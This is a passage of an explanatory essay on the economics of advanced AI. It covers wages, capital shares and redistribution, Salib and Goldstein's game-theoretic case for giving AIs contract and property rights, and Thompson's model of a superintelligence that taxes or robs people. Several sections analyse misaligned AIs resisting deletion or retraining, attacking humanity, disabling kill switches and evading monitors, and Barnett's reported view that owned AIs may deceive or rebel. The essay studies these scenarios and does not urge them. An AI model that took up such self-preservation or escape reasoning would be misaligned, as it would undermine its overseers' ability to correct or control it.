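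After a conversation with Hanson, Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2011) that he agreed human and machine wages would fall to subsistence level, because intelligent machines would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people. One reader replied that a machine's subsistence would probably cost less than a human's, and another that land rents would rise enormously. Caplan answered the concern about low wages by saying that people would also own land, capital and robots.

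Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that studying economics can make such outcomes harder to see. He complains that the word "capital" encourages economists to think of AGI as a kind of machine tool, when it could start companies, learn new skills and seize power. He also objects to how they reason about equilibrium. When a population grows, the new workers find new things to do, so the amount of work isn't fixed. When factories make more of a product, they usually learn to make it more cheaply. AGI would be both a worker and a product. An AI might therefore keep earning more than it costs to build, so firms would keep building more, and Byrnes concludes that the market would never settle. Supply and demand could still balance on any given day while the number of AIs exploded, and shortages of chips, energy or land might slow the growth. But if land runs short, AIs and people will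 be bidding for the same plots.

The objection most relevant to Hanson is that the textbook argument for trade only compares trading with leaving each other alone. It doesn't show that the stronger party does better by trading than by killing the weaker one and taking its property. An AI keeps 60 boards by buying its dinners from people, but the land under their kitchens might be worth far more to it. Comparative advantage gives AIs a reason to trade with people only if something else, such as Hanson's shared law, has already made robbery a bad option.

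### Whether labour's share must vanish

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reach a conclusion close to Restrepo's in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). In the past, they argue, the rich could not pull ahead without limit just by accumulating machines. A third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands, so additional hammers lowered their owners' returns and raised the wages of people who could use them. Once robots can wield the hammers, this limit disappears, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

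Brian Albrecht disputes this in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that capital's share of income may rise, perhaps to 60% or 70%, but thinks it can approach 100% only under extreme conditions. One such condition is that machines and people are perfectly interchangeable, which he says would make labour worthless. Restrepo's model is a counterexample, because in it compute can replace people in every kind of work and people still earn the value of the compute their work saves.

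The other possibility is that capital grows for ever. Albrecht argues that this requires the return on capital to always cover the cost of replacing old equipment plus the 3% to 5% a year that savers want for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder by making equipment obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30% of their value each year. At that rate, a chip has to earn about 35% a year before anyone has reason to buy another. Restrepo avoids this question by assuming that compute keeps growing.

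Albrecht also mentions land, which could bring diminishing returns and stop capital from growing without limit. That wouldn't necessarily help workers, because the income that no longer went to the owners of machines could go to landowners.

### Living on property

If wages stop covering living costs, people reach Hanson's second era and have to live on what they own, which for many is very little. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and that 42% held no shares as of 2022. The wealthiest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, and the bottom half hold 1%. The bottom half have about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help make robots or electricity. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture, and the pasture may be worth far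 more once AI firms need space for solar panels.

Poor countries face a similar problem. Their incomes have been catching up with those of rich countries partly because foreign machines and methods made their workers more productive. If machines replace the workers, each country's income depends mostly on the capital it starts with. Natural resources will help some countries, but they account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

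People who do own something also need to receive its returns. The fastest growth often happens in young private companies, which only founders, early staff and large investors can own. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute the rise largely to the growing importance of technology whose value outsiders cannot easily judge. AI might reverse the trend by helping small investors to value such companies or pool their savings. One reader of their essay expected the opposite, because new forms of capital would appear faster than ordinary investors could buy into them, and AIs would know first which ones to buy. The human share of capital would then fall to roughly zero even without theft.

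Returns also have to keep ahead of living costs and taxes. Suppose our retired teacher rents her home and has $200,000 in port shares that earn 20% a year. She receives $40,000, pays an eighth of it in tax, spends $30,000 and saves $5,000. If AIs then bid up rent, food and power so that her living costs rise by 20% a year, she falls $125 short in the second year. In the eighth year she runs out of shares, even though nobody has stolen from her and the port has paid 20% every year. If she had owned her home, higher rents would have hurt her much less, unless the property tax rose with the value of the land.

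In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the assumptions their prediction needs. One of these, which they never state, is that the world will keep supporting human life.

### A shrinking share of a growing fortune

Now suppose everything goes well. The law protects every owner, and people and AIs both earn 20% a year on their wealth. People start with 90% of all wealth and AIs with 10%. Each year people consume 5% of their wealth and AIs consume 1% of theirs, so human wealth grows by 15% a year and AI wealth by 19%.

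| Year | Human share of all wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 |
| 50 | 62% | about 1,100 times |
| 100 | 23% | about 1.2 million times |
| 200 | 1% | about 1.4 trillion times |

AIs own more than people from about year 64. By year 50, people are already about a thousand times richer than when they started, but their influence over the economy depends more on their share of total wealth than on how much they own. Shareholders vote in proportion to what they hold, and buyers bid against each other for a fixed amount of land. By year 200, AIs could outvote people in almost any company and outbid them for almost any site. Secure property rights therefore don't guarantee people influence, or perhaps even enough land to live on.

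The figures for the later years are not a forecast, since nothing could grow a trillionfold without hitting physical limits. But the fall in the human share hardly depends on high growth. If all wealth earned 6% instead of 20%, the human share would still drop to 56% after 50 years, but human wealth would have grown only 1.6 times. The outcome is also sensitive to small differences in returns. If AIs earned 22% while people earned 20%, the human share after 50 years would be 41%.

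Some owners' share of wealth shrinks because they consume more of what they own than others do. Trammell and Patel argue that wealth will end up with those who start out richest, save the most, invest for the fastest long-run growth and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. They have human families and charitable trusts in mind. An AI that can own property might fit the description better than any family, since it has no retirement to pay for and no children who might squander an inheritance. If the law barred AIs from owning property, wealth would still gradually move to the people and trusts that saved the most, and everyone else's share would still shrink.

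### Sharing out the capital

A fairly small tax would keep the human share of wealth at 90%. If a government took 3.6% of AI wealth every year and people saved all of the proceeds, human and AI wealth would both grow by 15.4% a year. Trammell and Patel think a progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide, is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They think democracies could find redistribution easier after full automation, because governments would no longer need to reward people for working hard.

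Collecting the tax would be harder. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, she might put all her new investment into the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of her capital after about a decade if the return is 5% a year, but in less than a year if it is 100%. Robot factories also need no local workforce, so they can be built almost anywhere. A country that attracted them could soon outgrow all other countries combined and ignore their sanctions. Governments could tax land and minerals without driving them abroad, but could raise no more than the roughly 5% of income that comes from natural resources. Albrecht adds that taxing capital hurts workers as long as production needs them, because savers respond by building fewer of the machines that make workers productive.

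A government that raised the money would still have to decide whether to hand out income or ownership. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) arrange the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital itself.

| Proposal | What people receive | How people control the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | They don't |
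| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | By voting for those who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from a state fund | Through the state, which votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | By voting as shareholders themselves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment of their own | By directing it, shutting it down or destroying it |

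People usually worry that a basic income would leave them dependent on the goodwill of the state and of rich owners after their work had lost most of its value. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports many people who don't work, especially the elderly. Rich taxpayers also keep one another paying, because their taxes fund the courts that punish any who cheat. But this arrangement could break down after a shock or a new bargain among the rich. It also relies on taxpayers being subject to the courts, and AIs might not be if they became the richest taxpayers.

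Trammell and Ho give three reasons for the government to hand out shares instead of a basic income that people could use to buy them. Many people would save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership also protects everyone, including those who own little, from a few owners with armies of drones. And a large public fund might invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, or get into private companies that are closed to them. The government could also forbid people to sell their shares, which would slow the loss of human wealth in the example by limiting what people could consume.

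These schemes would fail in different circumstances. A basic income stops when the government can no longer tax. A sovereign wealth fund or a citizen with her own shares can still collect dividends from a company that has moved abroad, but only if the company honours its share register. A kill switch is closer to what the textbook on property calls an economic right, because the owner can stop the machine whether or not a court supports her. Trammell and Ho compare using one to going on strike, but warn that building ways to destroy critical infrastructure could carry immense risks. The switch is also useless if the AIs that run the machine can disconnect it.

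## Contract and property rights for AIs: Salib and Goldstein's proposal

Hanson's plan assumes that AIs can own things and make agreements that courts will enforce, but today they can't. Software belongs to its maker, who may copy, retrain or delete it. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that keeping AGIs in this position would push both them and people towards violence. They propose giving AGIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have under private law. Because their aim is human safety, their argument requires only that an AI pursue its goals rationally, whether or not it is conscious or can suffer.

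The proposal is meant for misaligned AIs of moderate power. People can switch off a weaker AI, while a far stronger one could kill everyone and lose almost nothing by doing so, and no law would deter it. An AI between these extremes has some chance of escaping or defeating its owners but risks a great deal by trying. Salib and Goldstein think this range is wide and may include AIs that are better than people at most tasks.

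### Why ownership leads to a fight

Suppose an AI shares 40% of the goals of the company that owns it, and a new version would share 80%. The company will want to delete or retrain the old one. It also owns all the AI's time and everything the AI earns, so the AI cannot pursue its other goals independently. This gives the AI reason to escape or resist, but if it does, the police and the courts will side with the company. An AI that killed only the chief executive would still face everyone else, so if it attacks at all, it does best to disable humanity for good. People who discover such an AI have the same reason to disable it permanently.

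Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game. Each cell lists the AIs' payoff first and the humans' payoff second.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

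The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. That order rests on the assumptions that the winner can use what the loser would have consumed, that attacking by surprise is better than having to defend, and that a war between two prepared sides destroys the most. If peace were better for each side than a surprise attack, each would attack only out of fear of the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan pointed out that the dilemma disappears if one side knows it can win with little loss, and Salib agreed.

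The game also treats all AIs as one player and all humans as another. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic at first, since millions of copies with the same goals could act as one. But this simplification means the model cannot show whether AIs would stay at peace with each other, or whether some would side with humans against other AIs.

### Why punishment and a right to stay switched on fall short

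The threat of legal punishment, the obvious way to stop AIs from harming people, fails because the AIs already expect the worst punishment available. If a company already plans to delete an AI next week, threatening to delete it for theft or murder gives it no further reason to obey.

A right not to be deleted would at least give the AI something to lose. The company could still make it work for human ends nearly all the time, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. They suppose that if the AI obeys under these conditions, it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500.

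| | Humans exploit AIs | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

An exploited AI now does better by obeying than by attacking, and humans do better by exploiting an obedient AI than by leaving it alone. The peace lasts only while the exploitation continues. If humans left the AIs alone out of kindness, an attack would again be worth 5,000 to the AIs.

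The arrangement also depends heavily on the starting payoffs. An AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, and humans will prefer exploitation only if they get more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. A one-sided attack that yields 5,000 provides enough, but if it yields 3,999, no division satisfies both sides, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

An AI would also have little reason to believe the promise. Whatever the right gives the AI comes out of what humans could otherwise take, so people who saw AIs growing stronger would be tempted to withdraw the right and strike while they still could. An AI that expected this would attack first, which is the commitment problem in Fearon's account of war.

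### How contracts change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary contracts between people and AIs, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A contract not to destroy each other can't solve the problem, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to hear the case, and perhaps nobody left to sue.

Salib and Goldstein start with a sale between two strangers. The seller's goods are worth 1 to her and 6 to the buyer, who offers 3 for them. If both keep the agreement, each ends up with 3, compared with 1 if there is no sale. But in a one-off sale, each would gain more by cheating. A court that makes the cheater pay damages removes this temptation, though both sides lose something to legal costs.

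| | Without a court | With a court |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 3 each | 3 each |
| One performs, the other cheats | 0 for the honest party, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

When a court can enforce a contract, each party always does better by keeping it than by cheating, so they rarely need to go to court. A right to contract therefore benefits both humans and AIs in a way that a right not to be deleted doesn't, because each contract creates new value for them to share.

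An AI also needs property rights, or its owner could seize whatever it earned. It needs to be able to sue people who damage it or steal from it, because a buyer who could lawfully smash its computers could threaten to do so instead of making an offer. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to lend to Portuguese ones, because they could not recover a loan once the debtor was in prison.

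Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement. With these rights, an AI could hide new abilities, copy itself until AIs vastly outnumbered people, or improve itself and suddenly change the balance of power. They take no firm position on whether AIs should be able to vote.

### When peace pays more than attack

A single sale is worth 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But people and AIs can trade again tomorrow, while an attack ends the trading. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001. The game now looks like this:

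| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

The game is now a *stag hunt* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. An AI that expects humans to trade does best by trading too, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium because an AI that expects an attack does best by attacking first. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

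Raising the value of a lifetime of trade just above 5,000 does not make peace likely, because the AI must also trust humans to trade. If the AI thinks there is a probability p that humans will trade, and a lifetime of trade is worth V, then trading is worth pV to it and attacking is worth 1,000 + 4,000p. Trading is better only if p is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). At 1,667 sales, the AI would have to be 99.9% sure that humans will trade. At 2,000 sales it would have to be 50% sure, and at 3,000 sales 20%. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could build trust by granting rights early, while AIs are still weak and people could profitably exploit them, because only people who meant to cooperate would give up that profit.

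Only future trade gives an AI a reason not to attack, because it would normally keep its earlier profits if it did. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, however, treats an attack as replacing everything the attacker has earned so far. In a three-round example in an appendix, trade yields 4 a round and a surprise attack yields 10, so peace wins because three rounds of trade yield 12. But an AI that traded twice, kept the 8 and attacked in the third round would have 18. Both sides would foresee this, so they would have no reason to keep the peace in the second round, and therefore none in the first. Salib and Goldstein do say in a footnote that peace requires a game with no fixed end.

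They also leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds before peace becomes the better choice. That is true only if the players are very patient. With a discount factor of δ per sale, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.99, it is worth 300. With one sale a day, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing a gain next year at about 80% of the same gain today. With one sale a month, the figure is more than 99%. By the same calculation, a perfectly patient AI would attack if it saw more than a 1-in-1,667 chance of the relationship ending before each sale.

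Many AIs and people could trade at once, which would make each day's gains much larger. In general, for peace to last, the gain from trade in each period must be at least (1 − δ) times the prize for attacking. For example, an AI that discounts next year's gains by 5% will keep the peace if a year of trade with people brings in at least 5% of what it could get by attacking them.

Salib and Goldstein point to evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace between countries as studies finding the opposite. These results support the idea that trade reduces violence, but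 the people in them had similar abilities and could all keep offering each other something.

### What the winner could produce alone

The model's biggest gap is that the prize for attacking stays at 5,000 while the gains from trade add up every round. An AI that won would presumably keep working. If it could earn 2 a round without people, trade would be only 1 a round better and would take 5,000 rounds instead of 1,667 to make up for the forgone attack. If it could earn 3 a round alone, trade would never catch up.

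So people must keep contributing something the AI couldn't replace after defeating them. At first they could offer resources they own, but once they had sold those, they would have only their labour. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could keep that labour valuable for a long time. They imagine an AI that wants above all to find prime numbers, which are infinite in number. If computer chips limit its search, it may prefer to pay people to look after its servers so that every chip can search for primes. But if energy limits its search, it will do the maintenance itself, since people use more energy for the same work, and it will have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

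Filan also suggested that wages could be positive but too low to live on, and that explaining a task to a person could take the AI more effort than doing it. For example, a cleaner in a highly optimised server room might have to be told which parts never to touch and which need a particular broom. Salib accepted that either problem could arise. He said the argument doesn't need a guarantee that people will stay useful, but it does require that neither side can foresee a date when they won't. Filan joked that people had then better not look into the question. Salib answered that it is probably better to know, because people can use the early years of profitable trade to steer towards a future in which they remain useful.

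People could also make victory less attractive to AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs ever took over. This would hurt the AIs far more than it hurt people, who do most of their everyday computing on ordinary chips. The system doesn't have to work every time, because even a fair chance of losing the chips lowers the value of attacking. However, an AI might disable the system before attacking.

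### Courts that bind both sides

Perhaps AIs and people could trade by relying on reputation instead of new laws. Filan pointed out that most purchases are too small to be worth a lawsuit. His phone had been stolen in Britain, and going back there to pursue the matter would have cost more than the phone. Companies usually stay honest because an angry customer can tell other people.

Salib agrees that reputation is much of the reason people keep their agreements, but thinks it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Someone who pays a stranger $6,000 for a home battery also wants to be able to sue. Reputation also can't replace the law while an AI's owner may lawfully empty its account, because the owner could take the savings of even an AI known for perfect honesty.

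Courts must therefore be willing to rule against people, including the AI's maker, and strong enough to enforce such rulings. They must also be able to collect from an AI that loses a case. This is easy while the AI keeps its money in a bank and rents its computers from people, and harder if it owns the data centre and the robots that guard it. The proposal leaves human courts and parliaments in charge of the rules, but it works only while AIs have something those courts can take from them.

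Salib and Goldstein also respond to sceptics who think that law merely follows power. They argue that even if the incentives for peace already exist, a statute would give millions of officials, companies and AIs a focal point for coordination. No single judge could do this, and few judges would ignore the written law to enforce an AI's contract, even if they thought doing so was wise.

### Whether people would leave AI wealth alone

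Human governments could also break the peace by taxing or confiscating what AIs had earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and immigrants without a vote face the same risk, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would destroy valuable trade.

The comparison is imperfect because a foreign company can leave and may have a government to complain on its behalf, while AIs might have neither protection. The temptation to rob AIs would also grow with their wealth. Suppose AIs had saved 6,000 from past trades, and humans could seize this on top of the original 5,000. Humans would then need to expect another 3,667 sales, up from 1,667, for continued trade to be worth more than seizure. Human savings would tempt AIs in the same way.

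Trade could also strengthen the side that eventually attacks. Filan imagined giving an AI chips in exchange for treating a mole on his back, and the AI using them to get better at war before it treated the mole. Such a shift in power could provoke an early strike, as in the dispute over the data centres. Asked how worried to be about this, Salib said "medium worried". He agreed that if both sides can foresee when war will come, the model predicts war now. But he noted that the United States could seize Guatemala's resources without serious military resistance, yet buys its coffee instead. Even a side that is sure to win loses something by fighting, and the trade can go on for ever. The example supports his case only to the extent that AIs would keep needing something humans can supply.

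One answer is to let AIs earn and own property only if they accept limits on their own improvement. Whether an AI would accept depends on how it rates its chances in a fight today. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become powerful enough that it no longer needed people. They think this risk is worth taking because, in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks anyway.

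### Who would pay to train an AI that keeps its wages

A company that spends billions of dollars on training expects to own the result. Filan suggested that a law letting AIs keep their earnings might amount to a pause on AI development, since nobody could profit from building them. Salib agreed that if Congress simply granted the rights to any AI above a certain level of ability, companies would probably stop building such AIs or move abroad. They might also build systems that don't act as agents and so fall outside the law.

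His alternative is for the AI to repay its makers, perhaps with 15% or 20% of its revenue until they have received, say, a hundred times their investment. He pointed out that OpenAI had found plenty of investors despite a cap on their returns. An AI might accept the bargain too, since it would otherwise never have existed.

The debt could last a long time. An AI that cost $1 billion to train and paid 15% of its earnings would have to earn about $667 billion to repay 100 times the investment. With a cap of ten times the investment, it would have to earn about $67 billion. Until then, the payments would act as a tax on every sale to people, and some sales would no longer be worth making. Filan liked the cap because the tax would eventually end. Salib added that where peace was only just worth more than war, even a small tax could make war the better option.

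This reply explains how investors could get their money back, but not why a company would build such an AI when a rival, perhaps in another country, could own its AIs outright and keep everything they made. The proposal therefore seems to need either a law covering all the main producers or companies that fear their own AIs enough to give up some profit.

### Liability as a deterrent

Once an AI has wealth and expects to earn more, a court can match the punishment to the offence. It can impose a small or large fine, or bar the AI from a line of business, as states do with dishonest lawyers. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from spending money on weapons or political influence. They would also make AIs report how they use their computing power, much as public companies publish accounts.

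Salib and Goldstein would set the penalty by how far the offence helped the AI towards a position where nobody could control it. Damages are usually based on the harm done, but an AI that secretly makes itself more capable may not have hurt anyone yet. Suppose breaking a rule is worth 100 to an AI and inspectors catch one offence in four. The fine must then be more than 400 to deter it. If the AI owns only 300, no fine is large enough, and the court must also be able to take away more than 100 in future business. Too harsh a penalty is also dangerous, because an AI that expects to lose everything over a minor breach once again has nothing to gain from obeying.

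Liability also requires a defendant that can still be identified and made to pay. If an AI can move its money to a copy and delete itself, a judgment against it may be worthless. Salib told Filan that he and Goldstein were still working on how to identify an AI over time. He said corporate law might help, since it already gives one legal identity to a changing set of people and assets.

Monitoring would have to change as well. AI companies are developing methods to keep even a misaligned AI under control, for example by having another AI check every program it wants to run. Salib regards total control as a hostile move in the game, because it takes from the AI everything it might have gained. Such control is safe only if the owner is sure it will work. He would use the same methods more lightly, as policing that detects theft or hacking and otherwise leaves the AI to pursue its goals.

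### Barnett's broader case for AI freedom

Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch AI researcher, makes a related case in his 2024 essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, giving weight to the AIs' own interests as well as to human safety. An AI that people own may have to deceive them or rebel to pursue its goals, but it would have a lawful way to do so if it could choose its work and keep what it earns. So if AIs turn out to have interests that matter morally, Barnett's case for freeing them would be stronger than Salib and Goldstein's, and it would still hold once people had nothing left to sell.

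The safety argument does not justify freeing every AI system. A program with no lasting goals has nothing to gain from owning property and no motive to rebel if it can't. Freedom also does little to make an AI safer if it wants something people cannot sell it. Salib's example is an AI that values human suffering, and he told Filan that one really wouldn't want such an AI out in the world. Barnett has argued that AGI could push wages below subsistence, so people might need other income even if free AIs kept the peace.

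### What the law allows today

American law already lets software form contracts, but they bind the person or company the software acts for. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise upholds such contracts as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. If a shop's AI agent orders 500 chairs, the shop, not the agent, owes the money and can sue if the chairs never arrive.

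It is less clear who is bound when an agent does something its user never wanted. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned misleading information and isn't binding in the United States, but it shows how a court can hold a company responsible for what its software tells customers.

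An AI might be able to get around these limits by running a company, but Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. Limited liability companies are more flexible, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set one up, commit it in its operating agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. The program would in effect control a company that can own property and sue. Many states dissolve such a company if it has no members for 90 days, though Bayern suggests that two companies could avoid this by owning each other. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept the arrangement. A 2021 Wyoming law lets programs on a blockchain help manage a limited liability company, but the company still has members.

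Some US states have moved in the opposite direction from Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising AI personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, barring them from owning property or serving as company officers, and making their human owners or users liable for the harm they cause. The bill would give injured people someone to sue, but it would also rule out the property rights that are supposed to give an AI something to lose.

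## When a stronger AI would trade, tax or steal: Thompson's model

The economist Henry Thompson's *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* considers an AI so powerful that no court could make it pay, a case Salib and Goldstein don't offer their proposal as protection against. Thompson assumes a superintelligence that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare, and asks when it would still leave people something. His example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. He works through four games, each meant to put people in a weaker position than the last, and concludes that the AI would usually stop short of taking everything. The economist Tyler Cowen, who publicised the paper in Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), presented it as one contribution to a literature, not the final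 word.

### When people can punish theft

In the first game, the AI either buys the zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, people can do nothing, or they can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from buying, and least from punished theft, so it buys the zinc if it expects people to punish theft.

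The AI will expect punishment only if punishing it costs people less than the theft does. Suppose the stolen zinc is worth 50 to its owners. If it costs 20 to recover the zinc and punish the AI, they will do so, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc instead. If it costs 80, they will put up with the loss, and the AI will steal. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because perfect enforcement would cost too much. But an AI might be able to commit a million thefts worth 10 each, none of which would justify spending 20 on a response. People could pursue many small thefts together, or punish a few at a loss to deter the rest. The game doesn't cover these responses because it includes only one theft.

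This is the only one of the four games in which human law governs the AI.

### When people can leave for a rival

In the second game, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring territories. Each AI can take whatever it likes from the people in its own territory but cannot take anything from its rivals. If an AI takes everything, its people can move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less.

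Thompson borrows this idea from Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), which argued that households choose between towns by comparing their taxes and services. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) sets out the usual argument that competition drives out local governments that take too much, just as it drives out firms that seek excessive profits.

The local AI can now *skim*, which means taking little enough each period that people stay. The game repeats for ever, and people respond to an outright theft by leaving for good. Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything now, T what it gets each period by skimming, s what it gets each period after a theft, and δ its discount factor. The two courses of action are worth:

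- skimming for ever: T/(1 − δ)
- stealing everything now: S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that skimming is at least as good if T is at least S(1 − δ) + δs. Solving for δ gives the condition for restraint:

- δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

This is the same rule as for the two monthly traders at the start, except that skimming replaces honest trade. If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, δ must be at least 70/90, or about 0.78, for skimming to be worth as much as theft. At δ = 0.5, skimming is worth 60 to the AI and theft 110, so it steals. At δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 300 and theft 190, so it skims.

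For this protection to work, people have to be able to leave and take their production with them. A programmer could do that, but the owner of a zinc mine would have to abandon the mine. An AI that can seize anything in its territory might also stop people from leaving. A rival AI must also offer better terms, which Thompson suggests one might do because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. Finally, the AIs must leave each other's territory alone. Thompson assumes that they do, but in Hirshleifer's model such a division of territory can collapse when fighting is decisive.

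### When people are trapped under one AI

In the third game, people have nowhere to go, perhaps because one AI dominates all the others or because the AIs collude. The condition for restraint is the same, but this time s is low because people who have lost everything, and expect to lose whatever they make next, have little reason to produce more. An AI that wants zinc for years to come may therefore do better by taxing people lightly enough that they keep working.

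Thompson takes this argument from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson arrived at it while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, while a *stationary bandit* collects taxes year after year, so he gains when his subjects produce more. Olson calls this stake an *encompassing interest* and compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

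The ruler's share of his subjects' income determines how much he does for them. If he collects a third of any increase in their income, he gains by spending another dollar on roads or public order as long as it raises their income by more than three dollars. He also raises taxes until any further increase would shrink the economy so much that he collected less. Even so, his subjects are better off than under roving bandits.

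Thompson says the same reasoning would apply if the AI enslaved people. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised long-run output, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it. This reasoning offers little to people who produce nothing. An AI that wants its workers to stay productive has no direct reason to let a retired teacher keep her dividends. It might let her keep them if younger people would work less hard after seeing the AI take everyone's savings at retirement.

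In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Cowen doubts that stationary bandits are much better than roving ones. Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power rather than revenue. A ruler with a lot to lose may also resist reform more fiercely, for fear that a richer and freer society would overthrow him. A paperclip maker is closer to Olson's revenue collector than Stalin was, but it might also prefer people to stay poor if they could still threaten it.

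### Why the AI never trades in these two games

In the second and third games, the AI never trades, whatever its discount factor, because it gets more by skimming or taxing, which bring it zinc without payment. People survive as taxpayers, but the AI doesn't have to honour contracts or respect property, and no government can restrain it. So even if Thompson is right about both games, they show only that an AI may have reason to keep people alive and working, not that capitalism would persist between AIs and people.

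Markets might continue among the people themselves. Olson argues that a ruler who plans for the long term gains from enforcing his subjects' contracts and protecting their investments, because both raise the income he can tax.

Thompson adds that an AI might choose to commit to limits on what it takes, for instance a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would invest more. Suppose people produce 100 a year when the AI takes 30%, and would produce 200 if they believed it would never take more than 20%. The AI would then collect 40 a year instead of 30, but it would also have 200 to steal instead of 100. With s still at 10, the discount factor needed for restraint rises from 0.78 to 0.84, so the promise makes people richer but also makes robbing them more tempting. Olson thinks an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because a ruler with absolute power can overrule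 any judge who tries to enforce them.

### What the AI could earn without people

The results of both games depend on T being larger than s. If S stays at 100 and T at 30, the patience required rises quickly with what the AI can earn after a theft:

| AI's income each period after a theft (s) | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
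| 30 or more | none below 1 is enough |

Thompson assumes that s is below T because in his games the AI still relies on what the remaining people produce after a theft. But an AI that seized the mines and machines could run them itself. If it could earn 40 a period by doing so, theft would bring in more than taxing, both at once and in every later period. An AI with δ = 0.99 would value taxing people at 3,000 and robbing them at 4,060. A more patient AI would gain even more by robbing them, so no amount of patience would protect people.

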